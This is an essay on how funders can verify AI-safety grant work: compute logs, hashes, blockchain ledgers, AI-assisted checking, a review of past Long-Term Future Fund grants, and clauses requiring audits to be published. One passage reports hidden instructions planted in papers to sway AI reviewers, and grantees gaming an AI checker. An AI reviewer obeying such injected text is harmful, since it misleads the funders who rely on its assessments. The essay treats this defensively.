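Computing records are most useful for showing that reported work can't have happened as described. Suppose the benchmark team says it gave 1,000 tasks to each of 20 models five times, producing 100,000 answers, all through one commercial service. If each answer used about 3,000 tokens (the word fragments such services use to measure text), the total is 300 million. If the service billed the team for only 20 million, most of the answers must have come from somewhere else or never existed. A bill for 300 million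 would be consistent with the team's account but wouldn't prove it, because an unrelated project of the same size could produce the same bill.

To link a run to a published result, the team needs to save more than the provider does:

- a run number that also appears beside the result in the paper;
- the exact versions of the code, the model and the tasks;
- the settings, including any random seed, a number that lets someone repeat the same random choices;
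- the raw answers and the scores the team calculated from them.

The team can also send the funder a cryptographic hash of these files on the day of the run. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files, so the team couldn't later replace bad results without the funder noticing. A checker could then choose ten results from the paper, find their runs in the provider's log, and recalculate the scores from the raw answers. The checker needs the provider's log because the team controls all the other records and could have invented them.

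A team could still run 30 versions of an experiment and keep careful records of only the best one. The other 29 would appear in the provider's log, so the funder should ask the team to explain all its large jobs, including those that led to nothing. A team with unused credits might also run a pointless job to make it look as if the credits were needed.

Confidentiality limits these checks. A team with private test questions can't risk a checker leaking them. A developer may provide an unreleased model on condition that nobody outside the team sees its answers, and a provider won't share logs that reveal other customers' business. A hash can show that a file hasn't changed, but not whether it ever contained a real experiment, so someone has to see the contents. The funder could appoint a checker who signs the same confidentiality agreement as the team and reports only whether the records match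 the paper.

### Public payment ledgers

Some people propose tracking grants on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy so that nobody can quietly rewrite an old entry. If the funder sent the charity's first $100,000 over a public blockchain, anyone could see the amount, the time and the two addresses. They could also see if the charity then sent $8,000 to a third address.

But an address doesn't show who owns it. It might belong to a researcher, a cloud provider or the charity's director, and a payment label such as "benchmark work" is only the payer's description. The public trail ends if the recipient converts the money into ordinary dollars in a bank account. Even if everyone's identity were public, the ledger, like a register of grants, would show that a researcher received $8,000 but not what she did for it.

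A public ledger can help with a narrower question, such as whether a fiscal sponsor passed a grant on to the team. But telling the team what the sponsor has received would usually be enough, and wouldn't make researchers' salaries public.

A program on a blockchain can also hold the $75,000 for the second milestone and release it automatically. This protects the charity from a funder who runs out of money or changes its mind. However, somebody still has to judge whether the 1,000 tasks are good enough and enter the result into the program, and that judgment is the difficult part of the check.

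### AI-written reports and AI checkers

A long, well-organised report used to be some evidence of effort, but a language model can now write one in minutes. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited researchers to six applications a year as lead investigator. One person had submitted more than 40 in a single round, and the agency was concerned that AI tools had made this possible. A study by Dmitry Kobak and colleagues, published the same month, estimated that language models had helped write at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024.

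These figures cover applications and papers, so they don't show how many grant reports are written by AI or how many are false. A researcher who did the work and used AI to write a clear description of it has done nothing wrong. But funders should now give less weight to writing quality and more to working code, run records and a conversation with the team.

AI can also make checking cheaper. It could match every number in a report to a run, flag an invoice dated before the grant began, or try to run the delivered code. If it cut the cost of a check from $500 to $50 and worked equally well, the break-even grant in the earlier calculation would fall from about $83,000 to about $8,300, which is close to BlueDot's average grant.

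An AI reviewer might work less well on grant reports, because recipients can try to manipulate it. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers, from 14 institutions, that contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to give favourable assessments. A grantee could hide similar instructions in a final report, or use the funder's own model to revise the report until it passed. The funder can test its system by adding 20 false reports to a batch and counting how many it catches. A person should also read a random sample of the reports the system approves.

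### Looking back at old grants

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants for AI safety and related work, is one of the few funders in the field whose grants an outsider has assessed as a group. In its *April 2019* (2019) round, the fund gave $875,150 to 21 grantees and published its reasons, which gave later reviewers something to compare the results with. About two years after the April grants, Sempere (2021) reviewed that round and the previous one in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. For each grantee, he briefly searched Google and two online forums, then judged whether the project had achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable.

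| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If the six grants with unknown outcomes had also done so, the share would be 74%. Those six received 36% of the money, more than any other group. Sempere at first took the lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. A quick search therefore isn't enough to tell a wasted grant from one whose recipient doesn't publicise her work.

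The ratings are one person's judgment, and outsiders can't check most of them. Sempere kept the full assessments private, partly because a mistaken bad review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. He also left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest.

One assessment that Sempere did publish shows how hard it is to measure success even with good data. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected but noted that the views matter only if they lead to something else, such as new researchers or donors. Miles also had income from supporters, so the grant may not account for all the videos.

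Sempere found that people who had already done similar work tended to do better. A funder could use this to choose grantees, but funding only people with such experience would exclude newcomers.

The Fund's later reporting made such reviews harder. A single report in mid-2023 covered the sixteen months from January 2022 to April 2023. It omitted 52 grantees, who had received a total of $1.41 million, because they asked not to be included. Nobody outside the Fund can check what these grants achieved, though privacy may be reasonable for someone with a small grant who is unsure about a career in the field. The Fund could keep the names private and still let an independent reviewer assess a random sample, then publish the totals.

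### Agreeing to publish before anyone knows the result

Organisations that pay for research can also keep it private because they dislike the findings. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an audit of a Latin American government's system for predicting which children were at risk. The system had scored 3.9 million children, and its developers reported 0.94 on a measure of how well it ranked them. But at the threshold officials used, it detected only 73% of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. Galdon Clavell's organisation, Eticas, delivered the audit in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never released it. When she and Magaard described it six years later, confidentiality obligations required them to keep it anonymous.

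Eticas also audited a Brazilian system that predicts which hospital patients will get worse, and found that it underestimated the risk for younger women. The Inter-American Development Bank paid for that audit and published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard consider the unpublished audit more alarming. They propose that funders require publication in the contract, before either side knows whom the results will embarrass. Eticas has a commercial arm that sells audits and would gain if more funders required them, and a few cases can't show how common suppression is, but adding the clause would take very little effort.

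The contract could require the payer to publish the auditor's final report within 60 days of its completion, and let the audited organisation correct facts but not veto conclusions. If the payer missed the deadline, the auditor could publish the report. The requirement should also cover unfinished work, because otherwise a payer who expected bad results could cancel the audit to keep them unpublished.

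A requirement to publish can still fail if the organisation itself decides whether it applies. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers covered did so. Employers have a lot of discretion over whether their tools count, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

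AI safety research also needs an exception for results too dangerous to publish, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't discuss. The benchmark team might find a phrase that makes several public models ignore their safeguards. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a fault before describing it publicly, and the team could do the same. Waiting doesn't help with some findings, such as a way to make a virus more dangerous, because no company can fix them.

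The exception should apply only if the details would help someone cause harm, since a developer could otherwise call any embarrassing result dangerous. The contract could name an expert with no stake in the result to decide, and require a new decision every year. The team should still say publicly that it withheld something and how serious the problem is, and send the details to the people who can act on them. Such cases are probably uncommon, because concern about dangerous information accounted for a small minority of the Long-Term Future Fund's anonymous applications.

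The funder should pay for a withheld result just as it would for a published one, once a reviewer with permission to see it has confirmed the work. If the final $25,000 depended on publication, the team would have a reason to publish something that could hurt people.
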